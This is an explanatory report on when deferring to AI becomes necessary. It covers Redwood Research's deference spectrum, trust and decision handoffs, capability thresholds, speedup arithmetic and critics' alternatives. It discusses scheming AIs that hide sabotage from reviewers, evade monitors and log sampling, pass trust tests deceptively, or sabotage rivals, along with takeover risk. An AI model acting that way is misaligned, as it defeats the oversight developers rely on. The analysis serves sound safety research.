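# Building expert consensus on when deferring to AI becomes necessary

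## What deferring to AI means and why it might become necessary

Deference to AI means letting AI systems do work or make decisions that humans do not effectively check. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, the term mostly refers to deferring on the work of making the next generation of AI systems safe and deciding when and how to build it. Some researchers think that past some level of AI capability, humans will have to defer on nearly all of this work, because human work will be too slow and human checks will stop working. Others deny that any such level exists. The everyday words for this topic ("defer", "hand off", "necessary") cover several different questions, so anyone who wants to ask experts about the level, or to judge a claim that they agree on it, first needs to know which question the experts are answering.

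Human checking of AI work is already becoming sparse at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (the company concedes that counting lines overstates the gain), and human code review became a bottleneck. By August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there, according to ABC News's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while humans supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. But of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that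 automated monitors flag for a closer look each week, only about 50 reach a human, according to company figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Suppose the trend continues until Claude designs its own successor, and the design involves more code and experiments than the staff could read in a year. A person still approves the release, but would not find a flaw that Claude had hidden in the design. The company has then deferred to Claude, even if the decision formally belongs to a person.

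### Full and partial deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from the nonprofit safety lab Redwood Research, describes a spectrum. At one end, the developer assumes that its AI is a worst-case schemer, which pretends to be aligned (to want what the developers intend) while pursuing other goals. Control means safety measures that should hold even if the AI tries to subvert them, such as monitors on its actions, limits on its access and audits of its work.

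Under full deference, at the other end of the range, AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside risks (a rival's misaligned AI, a hostile state, a terrorist with a bioweapon) and set strategy. Humans have no control left, so nobody could stop the AIs if they turned out to be seriously misaligned.

Redwood Research wants the AIs to stay corrigible to some group of people even after humans defer to them. The AIs would follow the group's orders, be honest with it and leave it free to change their instructions. Humans would still decide questions like how to govern Earth in the long run. Under full deference, however, all of this depends on the AIs being disposed to obey, since no outside safeguard would enforce it. Humans could also keep a few top-level strategic decisions and take AI advice on them, but Redwood doubts that this would notably lower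 the standard the AIs have to meet.

Partial deference lies between the two ends and varies both in degree and by task. A developer whose control measures would catch clumsy misbehavior but miss a careful schemer might let AIs handle some hard-to-check research while humans do the rest. Or it might accept an AI's answer to one question outright while still restricting what the AI can do as it works. Redwood Research expects task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference does. It also sketches a staged version in which AIs take over everything except strategic choices, which humans make until later models can. This stage would probably be short, because human labor could quickly become too slow to be worth waiting for.

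### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

Another distinction is between trust handoffs and decision handoffs. A trust handoff puts AIs in a position where they could take over if they chose to. A decision handoff lets AIs make the important decisions, formally or in practice. People also use both terms for lower-stakes cases, which are already common.

A programmer makes a small trust handoff when she lets a coding model write most of her codebase and the model could plant a security hole that she would miss. A company would make a large one if it ran thousands of copies of a model that is much better than its staff at programming and security, let those copies help secure the network they run on, and had them design and align the next model.

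The same programmer makes a small decision handoff when she stops choosing how to organize her files and accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously absurd. A government committee with formal authority over a superintelligent system could make a large one. The system negotiates a treaty with a foreign power, and the committee approves the treaty without discussion because the system has persuaded it that every objection it ever raised was wrong.

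Either handoff can happen without the other. The company in the example may still make every strategic decision itself, yet have no protection if its AIs act against it. It may not have noticed this change if it only gave a more capable model the same access as the previous one. Conversely, an official can follow the recommendations of a system that she could switch off at any time.

The two handoffs also call for different kinds of reassurance. Before a trust handoff, people need to know that the AIs won't turn on them. Before a decision handoff, they need to know more than that, because even an honest and obedient AI may have a different attitude to risk or subtly different aims, and so make choices its owners would not have made. People may still have to make a trust handoff to get better decisions, since there may be no way to have AIs run research or diplomacy in an emergency without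 also giving them the means to take over. Full deference involves both handoffs. Critics find the terms vague, and they are partly right, because neither handoff has a measurable threshold.

### The two arguments for necessity

One argument is about speed. Redwood Research holds that refusing to defer becomes increasingly uncompetitive as AIs improve. The mechanism is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which Anthropic also invokes to explain its code-review bottleneck: the parts of a process that do not speed up cap the pace of the whole. If humans keep a share h of the work and AIs do the rest s times faster, the whole goes

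1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Redwood guesses that AIs no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. Take s = 30, and let human checking make up a tenth of the original work. The developer then speeds up 7.7 times, and no improvement in the AIs could ever get it past 10. A rival that drops the human checks speeds up 30 times. The real gap would be smaller, because experiments also wait for computing hardware, and dropping the checks does nothing about that. But the gap grows as the AIs get faster, and a developer that wants to close it has to check less or get the rival to slow down.

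The other argument is that control stops working. Control depends on humans, or machines they trust, recognizing or blocking sabotage, and both get harder as the AI gets more capable. They are hardest for the most important work. For example, nobody can tell whether a strategy for managing AI risk is right when the AI proposes it. Redwood Research concludes that control becomes infeasible once systems are sufficiently capable, but it sets aside the possibility that a trusted, weaker AI could control a stronger one. In that arrangement nobody controls the weaker AI, so humans would still be deferring to it.

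This argument applies even if a developer has no rivals, but only if the developer goes on to build AIs too capable to control. A developer without competitors could stop short of that level.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built a research program on the failure of human supervision in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from the premise that humans won't reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so that alignment methods which rely on human feedback will not scale. The plan was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it align superintelligence step by step. Before relying on the first such researcher, the team meant to

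- use AIs to help people evaluate other AIs on tasks that are hard to judge,
- automate the search for bad behavior and for suspicious internal workings, and
- train misaligned models on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team had four years to do its work but lasted less than one. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders left, and moved its members to other research in the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the computing promise.

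OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team ended, but alignment, the whole purpose in 2023, is now one use among several. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's research organization already gets 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The company wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, which is well short of full deference, and it admits that it does not yet know how to get safely to AIs that build their own successors.

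Neither argument for necessity depends on AIs being better moral judges than people. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes that separate case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AIs could surpass humans in virtue, intellect and speed, so humans should hand them most high-stakes decisions once the AIs are aligned and well tested. Someone could accept this and still think humans could go on deciding perfectly well, or could dread deference while thinking it unavoidable.

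### Necessary, sufficient, or just the best option left

The question "when should we defer?" can refer to three different points:

- The necessity threshold is the AI capability level past which no strategy that keeps humans deciding meets a stated goal at acceptable risk, under stated constraints.
- The sufficiency threshold is the level of capability and alignment at which an AI could do the deferred work well.
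- The indifference point is where deferring looks no worse than the best available alternative.

AIs need more than raw ability to be good enough to defer to. Redwood Research argues that they must also not be scheming, must have good judgement in areas where feedback is poor or absent, and must really try at messy conceptual work that no one can grade. They don't have to be perfect. Redwood hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out aligned and wise enough make their successors more so, and the errors shrink with each generation. It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but much less sure how hard it is to get there.

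A hypothetical case shows that the three points need not coincide. A developer will accept a 5% risk of catastrophe. Its newest model codes so well that it could hide sabotage from every reviewer, and a careless rival is six months behind. If the developer keeps humans in charge of each step, the rival overtakes it and the risk is 40%. The model isn't scheming, but it judges alignment research poorly and keeps endorsing elegant arguments that no experiment supports. The developer is past the necessity threshold because no human-run strategy gets the risk down to 5%. The model is below the sufficiency threshold because it would do the work badly if put in charge. Deferring to it is still the better option, since that carries a 30% risk rather than 40%.

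This combination is dangerous, and there are reasons to expect it. Taking over may not require all the abilities that safety research does. Redwood Research thinks it unlikely, but possible, that a full AI takeover comes before AIs can fully automate safety work. Commercial pressure makes the mismatch worse. Companies can score code quickly and train on the score. They have much less short-term reason to improve a model's judgement in fields without feedback, and no short-term reason to rule out scheming, because a scheming model that waits to act looks at least as good as an honest one.

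Of the three, the indifference point is the easiest to mistake for a sign that deferring is safe. Redwood Research warns that deferring at that point might eventually be extremely risky as time runs out, and that with little enough time it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. An expert may therefore say developers should defer at a given level and still think that doing so would probably end in disaster.

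If the rival in the example agreed to stop, and each side could verify that the other had, the developer's lead time would go from six months to several years. Lead time is how long the developer can spend on safety before a rival or another outside risk forces it to act. The risk of the human-run path would fall to 4%, and deference would no longer be necessary, even though the model would be the same. "Necessary" always means necessary for some goal under some constraints, and in the original example the constraint was that no long pause was available.

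Redwood Research openly assumes that developers will be short of time. It says full deference is likely the best strategy for a developer that cannot get more time, but it states that it won't argue for this claim and would much prefer more time. Given decades, it would slow AI progress as a whole, or pause immediately and pursue other routes such as human augmentation. Whether anyone can get that time is a political question. Anthropic argues that when one lab pauses alone, this mostly changes which lab is ahead. A meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

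Whether a developer needs to defer to AI depends as much on its goal as on its constraints. A developer that only wants to avoid building a dangerous AI can do so by building nothing. Deference starts to look necessary when the developer also wants to protect the world from what other people build.

### Believing an AI and giving it power

Philosophers use "deference" for a question about belief, so they may understand a question about deferring to AI quite differently than other experts do. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when it is rational to accept an AI's output over the judgement of less accurate human experts. One answer, preemptionism, is that the AI's output should replace the user's own reasons altogether. The argument for it is that if an AI has a record of reliably outperforming the user, mixing in the user's own judgement will on average make the result less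 accurate.

Lange rejects this. AI systems are opaque and show few outward signs of failure, so users may come to treat them as infallible or assume that they have already accounted for everything the user knows. He defends a "total evidence" view, on which the user treats the AI's output as a weighty reason to be considered alongside their other reasons. In practice, the user defers by default but holds back if the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not take into account. Lange thinks that few current systems will easily qualify for this default trust, though narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close.

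A radiologist who accepts such a system's reading of a scan changes her mind about the scan, but she can overrule the system tomorrow, and it gains no power over the hospital. Lange's account requires a competent human like her who can notice when something has gone wrong, whereas full deference begins when no human can. His test also depends only on the system's reliability, but the need to defer depends on how bad the alternatives are. In the invented case above, the model's recurring errors would give Lange grounds to withhold deference, but the developer might have to defer anyway.

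## Where researchers place the threshold and how they derive it

Nobody has quantified the necessity threshold. Researchers who try to locate it usually describe a kind of AI, one about as good as the best human safety researchers, and argue that humans should defer once such an AI exists and looks trustworthy. This criterion identifies which AI would be good enough, but whether a developer has to use it depends on how much safety work is left and how much time there is to do it. Estimates of both are guesses.

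### The weakest AI that can do the job

Redwood Research has the most detailed derivation. It takes for granted that the developer is in a hurry and plans to defer, and asks which AI to defer to. Its answer is an AI only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, put the results into practice and set strategy. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Smarter AIs are more likely to be scheming, and better at hiding it.
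2. Even AIs that aren't scheming get harder to oversee as they get smarter. This makes it harder to train them to try properly at work that nobody can grade.
3. Weaker AIs are easier to control in the run-up to deferring, and do less damage if someone steals or misuses them.
4. AIs at the level of top human experts would already work very fast, so the developer gains little by waiting for smarter ones.
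5. The developer should therefore defer near the minimum, and let those AIs work out whether to build and trust anything smarter.

The fourth step matters because the obvious reason to wait for a smarter AI is that it would get more done. Redwood compares an AI that works 20 times faster than people with one that works 500 times faster. With either AI, humans first need at least a few months to make deferring safe. If the work after that would take people 100 days, the slower AI would finish in five days and the faster one in about five hours. Saving about five days after months of preparation is a small gain for a higher risk of scheming.

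Specifying a sufficient level is much harder than specifying a minimum, and Redwood says "we don't really know" what would suffice. Its working target is an AI whose abilities and judgement are competitive with those of top human experts in safety research and in handling the wider situation. The AI should also be aligned enough that the result is about as acceptable as giving the job to a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. The AIs would have to stay that good through an enormous amount of work, perhaps with hundreds of thousands of copies running at 50 times human speed for months. Redwood guesses that most of the difficulty lies in matching the experts over even one month.

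Top experts disagree about nearly everything important in AI safety, which makes them an odd standard. Redwood replies that the judgement of any of several prominent people would probably do, and names Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, who disagree a great deal. AIs with slightly worse judgement might make progress five times more slowly, but there would be enough of them to pursue several approaches at once. Human researchers would also bring the same disagreements to the job. This reply addresses the risk of wasted effort better than the risk of a single irreversible mistake, because humans making a bad strategic choice at human speed leave others some time to object.

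The premise most likely to fail is that an AI just capable enough to defer to would have only modest capabilities overall. AI strategy offers few past cases to learn from, so AIs might need to learn from scarce data as efficiently as top experts do. An AI that could do this could also train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and might soon be far beyond human level in most fields. The weakest AI worth deferring to would then already be extremely powerful. Redwood guesses that AIs can make up for less efficient learning with other strengths, but it isn't confident, and it counts this doubt as one reason to find deference less attractive.

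The first step is also uncertain. Some scheming might come from careless feedback in training, and a larger model that needs fewer examples could be trained on a smaller set that people have checked more carefully.

### The same level in measurable units

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar threshold in its rough draft of an alignment roadmap, which accompanies its scenario *AI 2040*. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary that quotes the roadmap at length, "Min-H" is the level of general capability at which handing off to AI becomes viable. An AI at this level could at least automate both AI research and ongoing safety research, once the developer had aligned it and patched some narrow weaknesses. The plan is to stop scaling at Min-H, spend most of the remaining lead time making the AIs trustworthy, and then hand off.

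One of the roadmap's two authors gave an 80% interval of 5 to 100 times for how much AIs would speed up AI research at Min-H. The summary's author put the median at about 40. Elsewhere, the roadmap associates a 15-fold speedup of research labor with a "superhuman coder", so the interval runs from well below that milestone to far above it. Two experts could therefore agree to defer at Min-H while imagining AIs with very different capabilities.

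The two documents are also not independent, so counting them as two expert opinions in favor of the same threshold partly counts Ryan Greenblatt twice. He co-wrote the Redwood essay, according to LessWrong's *Handoff*, and is one of six named authors on *AI 2040*, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. *AI 2040* also builds directly on the essay.

Min-H is the capability half of the sufficiency threshold. The roadmap uses Max-C for the highest capability at which control is still effective and practical, and tentatively places it above Min-H. If this is right, control would still work at the recommended handoff point, and developers would hand off there because they lacked time. If it is wrong, developers would lose control of their AIs before any AI was capable enough to take over the safety work.

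### The self-correcting process and the 90% estimate

Redwood can aim for such a low level because it hopes for a Basin of Good Deference, in which each generation of AIs makes the next more trustworthy. The first AIs would have to be good enough to improve their successors' alignment and judgement, and to hold back a successor that wasn't ready, but they wouldn't have to know how to align a superintelligence. Their time would be limited, because they would also have to stay capable enough to deal with rivals and other outside dangers.

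How much time the AIs need depends on what Redwood calls the deference-goodness tax, the research effort needed to keep a given level of capability inside the basin, relative to the effort needed to reach that capability. The tax could be negligible if somebody finds methods that keep working as AIs improve, or it could be ten times the capability effort. At ten times, AIs that needed a week to build a better model would need ten more weeks, with the same resources, to make it safe to trust. The AIs might get those weeks by negotiating with rivals, sabotaging them or persuading governments to act. Redwood hopes the tax will fall over time, because it expects this work to benefit more from extra AI labor than capability research does.

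Redwood thinks that, given a good start, the AIs have a pretty high chance (">90%?") of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 50 times human speed, each copy could do about four years of thinking in that month.

This estimate is easy to misquote because it assumes a good start. If the chance of a good start were 50%, and a bad start always ended badly, the overall chance of success would be about 45%. The roadmap, which assumes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months, gives a far more pessimistic assessment of the whole path. According to the summary, it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan. The two views are compatible if a good start is unlikely.

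A developer would also have trouble telling whether it had built an AI fit to defer to. Redwood suggests testing AIs in fields where people can judge the results, or seeing whether they can reproduce safety research that its human authors never published. A trial project a fifth as long as the AIs' real assignment would also be practical, but judging the results is a bigger obstacle than the trial's length. In conceptual work, people can take many months or years to check several years' worth of research, and Redwood expects testing rushed into a few months to be a huge mess. All of these tests assume that someone has already ruled out scheming, since a scheming AI would try to pass.

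### Comparing AIs with the people they would replace

Some researchers set the threshold by comparing AI agents with human overseers. Their case for "passing the buck" to AI depends on whether the developer would be safer with AI agents overseeing its AI development than with people doing it, not on whether deferring is safe in an absolute sense. Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and grow tired of alarms, so the agents don't need to be perfect. But the agents have to be at least as capable as people at the parts of the job that matter for safety, and they have to behave as well on the real job as they did in tests.

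A developer could check capability much as it checks job applicants, with interviews and work trials. Trust is harder to establish, and this approach offers four possible grounds for it:

- The agents are aligned, and will stay aligned until they have finished the job.
- They can't get around safeguards that other AIs operate, for instance because no agent can tell which of its peers would report it.
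- They have incentives to behave, as human employees do.
- Further human research on whether to defer would add little.

The last of these is the least obvious. Imagine that a developer trains agents to imitate its own safety staff and, while it can still control them, has them do the equivalent of several years' research into whether it should defer. People check a sample of the logs for sabotage, including some that colleagues planted to test the checks. If the agents conclude that the developer should defer, and the reviewers catch the planted sabotage and find no other, the real staff would probably have learned little more by spending those years on the research themselves.

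This standard gives a different threshold from Redwood's. It marks the point at which deferring to AI would be as good as relying on the developer's own staff, and it does not address whether continuing to rely on the staff would be viable. A company with careless overseers would therefore reach the threshold sooner than one with excellent overseers, and either could reach it without having any competitors.

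Its weak premise is that good behavior in tests will carry over to a job that is far longer and harder to judge. Supporters propose to work up to that job in small steps. Agents that have proved reliable on three-month projects would vet agents for six-month projects, and so on, correcting small errors at each step before they grow. But the first agents learn from human judgements of alignment research. If people can't tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, training rewards persuasion, and later steps start with agents that already have this flaw.

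### Decades of work in three months

Time pressure is part of the case for an early handoff. Suppose a responsible company has a reckless rival that is three months from a software-only singularity, in which AIs improve AI software ever faster without new hardware. To deal with the threat, the responsible company must build extremely powerful AIs of its own, and doing so safely might take 25 to 125 years of research at the ordinary human pace. To finish within three months, the research would have to go 100 to 500 times faster.

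AIs with only human-level judgement might manage this. They would think about 50 times faster than people. Going from 1,000 people to 100,000 AIs might multiply output by another 10 to 20, rather than 100, because research doesn't divide neatly among workers. Working around the clock would triple it. These guesses multiply to between 1,500 and 3,000, which leaves some room for waste. But if people had to understand and check the work, even good oversight tools might allow a speedup of 10 but not 100. If these estimates are right, the company has to give up checking or miss the deadline.

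Amdahl's law shows how little human work such a deadline allows. If humans do a share h of the work and AIs do the rest s times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s), which never exceeds 1/h, however large s is. A 10-fold speedup therefore requires h below 10%, and a 100-fold speedup requires h below 1%. As an illustration, using this report's own numbers and not any researcher's estimate, if h is 5% and AIs are 100 times faster than humans, the project goes about 17 times faster. That is enough to fit four years of work into three months, but not 25 years of work.

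In the next table, the workload is fixed and the lead time varies. The human shares are upper limits that could be reached only if the AIs were infinitely fast.

| Lead time | Speedup needed for 25 years of work | Largest human share | Speedup needed for 125 years of work | Largest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100 | 1% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 25 | 4% | 125 | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 40% | 12.5 | 8% |

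The AI is the same in every row, but people could do almost none of the work with three months of lead time and more than a third of it with ten years and the smaller workload. The necessity threshold therefore depends on workload and lead time as well as capability, so an expert who names only a capability level has left out much of the answer.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not forecast, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence by roughly ten years, from 2030 to 2040. One of its authors explains in the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A* that the roadmap assumes much less lead time than the main plan, under which many people would have years to work with roughly human-level AIs. The group's advice to hand off at Min-H is therefore meant for a world in which its preferred plan has failed.

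The roadmap's estimates suggest that AIs under human supervision would fall far short of a 100-fold speedup. The roadmap predicts that when AIs speed up AI research labor by 3 to 15 times, they will speed up safety research by only about 3 times on average, because safety work is more confused and harder to verify. According to the summary, one version of the estimate raises the AI research speedup to the power of 0.6. A 15-fold speedup of AI research then gives a 5-fold speedup of safety research, and a 100-fold speedup gives about a 16-fold one. The last figure is probably too high, since the roadmap predicts that safety work will lag further behind at higher levels.

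The workload is the least well-supported number in the early-handoff argument. The range of 25 to 125 years is an assumption about how long several breakthroughs in machine learning and philosophy might take, and it isn't based on a list of tasks. One researcher on Anthropic's alignment blog similarly expected in 2025 that a definitive way to tell whether a model is aligned could easily take many years to find, and that developers can't count on being able to wait. But the researcher also expected that people could still muddle through without one. If muddling through took two years of work instead of 25, finishing in three months would require only an eightfold speedup, and humans could do up to an eighth of the work.

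The deadline is also open to doubt, because it assumes that a rival that automates its AI research will soon have superintelligence. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating research and development is not enough for that. If Reed is right, the responsible company might have years rather than the months assumed in the argument.

Amdahl's law assumes that people and AIs can't do their parts of the work at the same time, which may be too strict. Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, expects people to be busy even after a handoff, partly because AIs would consult them in fields that the AIs hadn't mastered, such as philosophy and large-scale forecasting. If the AIs can do other work while they wait for an answer, human help adds little delay. Otherwise, human help with just 2% of the work would cap the speedup at 50-fold, and a 100-fold speedup would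 be impossible even after the company had stopped checking anything.

### More output than people can read

Human checking might also fail simply because there is too much to check. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) that automated researchers would write far more than people could read. He imagines 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 100 million words a day. The agents would produce 10,000 times as much. If their number grew in line with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach a million in four years.

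Some of these inputs are generous. The rate of 1,000 tokens per second comes from a test of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on recent Nvidia chips, and Lermen assumes that whenever one agent waits for a result, another uses its computing power. But the conclusion would hold even if the agents were ten times slower, because they would still write 1,000 times as much as the readers could read. The number of agents is also plausible, given the roughly 30,000 that ABC News reported at Anthropic in August 2026.

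The arithmetic leaves open whether checking AI research requires reading all of it, since the head of a laboratory doesn't read every notebook. Suppose people read a random one in 10,000 of the agents' work logs. If the agents cut the same corner in 30,000 logs, the readers have about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If one agent plants a back door in the next model and only one log shows it, the chance that they read that log is one in 10,000. Random sampling is therefore good at finding widespread bad habits but almost useless against a single careful act of sabotage, which a schemer would be likely to attempt.

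Developers would therefore use other AIs to read everything and pass on what looks important. Lermen has two objections. People tend to stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results turn out fine. More seriously, an automated overseer that condenses 10,000 pages into one has to be reliable and aligned, and building such a system is one of the goals of alignment research. People who rely on its summaries are deferring to the overseer instead of the researchers.

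This is a strong argument that a company running AI research at this scale is already partly deferring to AI, regardless of its rules. The argument that the company has no choice is weaker, because it could run fewer agents or have them wait. Whether either option is feasible again depends on its lead time.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect companies to follow any of these derivations. According to the roadmap's summary, it predicts that AI companies will scale past the relevant thresholds too quickly, and so trust AIs too early, yet hand off decisions too late because of a misplaced wish to keep humans in the loop. It expects most companies never to decide to hand off, and to keep building more capable AIs until people are too slow to follow what is going on.

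Redwood describes motives that could lead to this. Handing off sounds scarier than training a more powerful model, even though the training may add more risk. A company might deny that it was deferring to its AIs, and so never have to show that they were trustworthy enough. It might also avoid building AIs with good judgement, because they could tell its staff that the company was being reckless. It would still defer wherever doing so made money, such as in coding and AI research, and so take on most of the danger without getting the AIs' help on safety and strategy.

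The two halves of the prediction are compatible. Even if AIs don't yet deserve trust, people should be quicker to let them make decisions once the AIs are in a position to take over. At that point, keeping decisions in human hands no longer prevents a takeover but still causes delays. This holds only if the AIs would decide better than people. A company wouldn't be making a mistake if it delayed handing over decisions because its AIs, though honest, were too willing to take risks.

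The prediction about trust is better justified because it only requires models to keep improving while their access stays the same, and no one has to choose anything for that to happen.

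## Disputes over whether deference is ever necessary

Asking experts at what level of AI capability humans must defer assumes that such a level exists and that someone will build AI that capable. Some people who have thought hard about this reject one assumption or the other. Others don't think necessity matters much, because they would hand decisions to good enough AIs even if nothing forced them to. AI companies quarreled publicly over these questions in late 2026 and often conflated them.

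### Never building an AI that powerful

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that people could stay in charge of superintelligent AI on terms worth having. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that every alternative he knows of to letting AIs take charge is "at least as doomed or cursed", except not building superintelligent AI. He thinks the others lead to something worse or are so unstable that they would fall apart. He also thinks most AI companies know that handing over is a bad solution, but don't have a better one and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs.

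Mowshowitz accepts that deference becomes necessary at some level of AI capability, at superintelligence or below, but not that anyone has to reach that level. If a survey asks when deference becomes necessary and offers "never" as an answer, he might well choose it. Someone who thinks people can supervise any AI, however capable, might also choose "never", but they would deny that such a level exists.

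He reviews the available plans but doesn't prove that no better one is possible, and he says it would be really good if somebody came up with one. His own plan also has to bind everybody, because if only one company declines to build superintelligence, its rivals can still build it. The plan therefore needs the same verified international halt that Anthropic considers so hard to arrange.

Redwood Research is closer to this position than its detailed advice on deferring might suggest. It too would much prefer a long pause, and it recommends that a developer defer fully to AI only if the developer can't get more time. But Mowshowitz defines handoverism as planning to let AIs take charge, which covers Redwood's preparations even though Redwood would rather not use them.

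The dispute over whether deference is ever "necessary" reflects a disagreement about whether to prepare for the case where no pause happens. If governments hear that researchers have a plan for deferring safely, they may feel less need to negotiate a pause. But if negotiations fail and nobody has prepared, developers will probably defer anyway, to AIs that nobody has tested for the job. Which danger is greater depends mostly on how likely a long pause is, and AI experts have no special insight into that.

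### Monitoring by AIs and a cap on the pace

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, believes that people should keep control of AIs and can use other AIs to do so. As Mowshowitz describes the proposal, AI monitoring and control would keep humans in charge, and aligned AIs would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them all below the level at which one could endanger the world. That level presumably rises as defenses improve, so an AI that could bring down today's power grids might be harmless once better AIs have spent a year securing them.

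Barak doesn't think this is happening. He expects people to lose control quickly on the current path, so his proposal needs slower progress as well as better monitoring. Suppose, for example, that a company takes four months to build and test monitors for each new generation of models. The monitors are ready in time if a generation arrives every six months, but if one arrives every two months, then after a year the company has built six generations and tested monitors for only three.

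A cap of one generation every four months would solve this company's problem only if someone knew that four months was the right figure, defined a generation so that nobody could cheat, and made every rival comply. Mowshowitz objects that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement such a cap, and that without one the plan amounts to improving existing methods bit by bit and hoping for the best.

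The objection is serious, but it also applies to Mowshowitz's plan, because not building superintelligence requires a limit and somebody to enforce it too. A fixed ceiling may be easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors need to know only what a developer has built, not how fast it is improving. But it is harder to get companies to accept a ceiling, since they would have to give up the most valuable product for good.

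Barak's proposal rejects full deference but still involves partial deference, because people would rely on the AI monitors. Experts who agree on the facts might still disagree about whether to call this keeping humans in control or deferring to the monitors.

An earlier idea put the safeguard inside the AI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), that capable systems should have to ask a person before taking any consequential step, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "okay", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even set a quiz. Schulman called this arrangement a leash, though he admitted the word was slightly off because the model would hold its own leash.

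That detail limits what the leash can do, because a scheming AI could choose not to ask, or could teach a misleading lesson. Schulman said explicitly that he was describing a future in which people had stayed on top of the alignment problem. He worried that even well-behaved AIs would end up running companies, and perhaps armies and governments, because they decide faster than people and are easier to manage. In this report's terms, the leash defends against decision handoffs but not trust handoffs.

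It would also be slow, though how slow depends on what counts as consequential. If a lesson and a quiz take half an hour, one person can approve 16 actions in an eight-hour day. A company with 30,000 agents, each taking one consequential action a day, would need 1,875 people working full time on lessons and approvals. A rich company could afford that, but not if every agent took 20 such actions a day. Schulman expected a lot of pressure to drop the leash for this reason. But he thought the most serious flaw was that regulators would use the leash to stop AIs from doing useful work. He compared this to New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because their union lobbied for them.

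Human overseers may also get worse at overseeing AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's AI agents weaken human oversight of them. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to check an agent's output, but the products give them almost no means to do it well. Research on automation in several fields has also found that long use of automated systems damages critical thinking. They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as no less important than the agent's abilities, with tools that support judgement and working rules that keep people in practice.

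If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the threshold at which deference becomes necessary can fall even if the AI doesn't change, because people can lose the skills needed to check its work. Engineers who have spent the past three years approving a model's work may be unable to check it, even if those who spent the past ten years reading code still can. Barak's and Schulman's proposals would then become harder to carry out the longer people wait. Mitchell and colleagues blame design choices that companies could reverse, so the damage isn't inevitable. Their position paper does not measure how fast reviewers at AI companies are losing these skills.

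### Handing over because AIs would decide better

Bentham's Bulldog would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs even if people could go on making them. The essay is mainly about whether to hand off and says less about when, but it does set conditions:

- There should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, for example from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving.
- They should be good at moral philosophy, perhaps better than the best humans in the judgement of professional philosophers.
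- They should be willing to change their values in response to argument, so that a handoff doesn't lock in today's mistakes.
- Their preferences should otherwise be stable, which those of current models are not.
- They should have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AIs.
- People should hand over most decisions only once the AIs are immensely more intelligent than they are.

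The last condition is almost the reverse of Redwood's advice to defer to the weakest AI that can do the job. Redwood wants AIs to get a developer through an emergency, and a smarter AI is more likely to be scheming. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to settle questions such as how to use the resources of space, where getting the best answer matters more than getting one early. Experts who disagree about whether humans should defer to AI "at superintelligence" or "at human level" may be thinking of these two different jobs.

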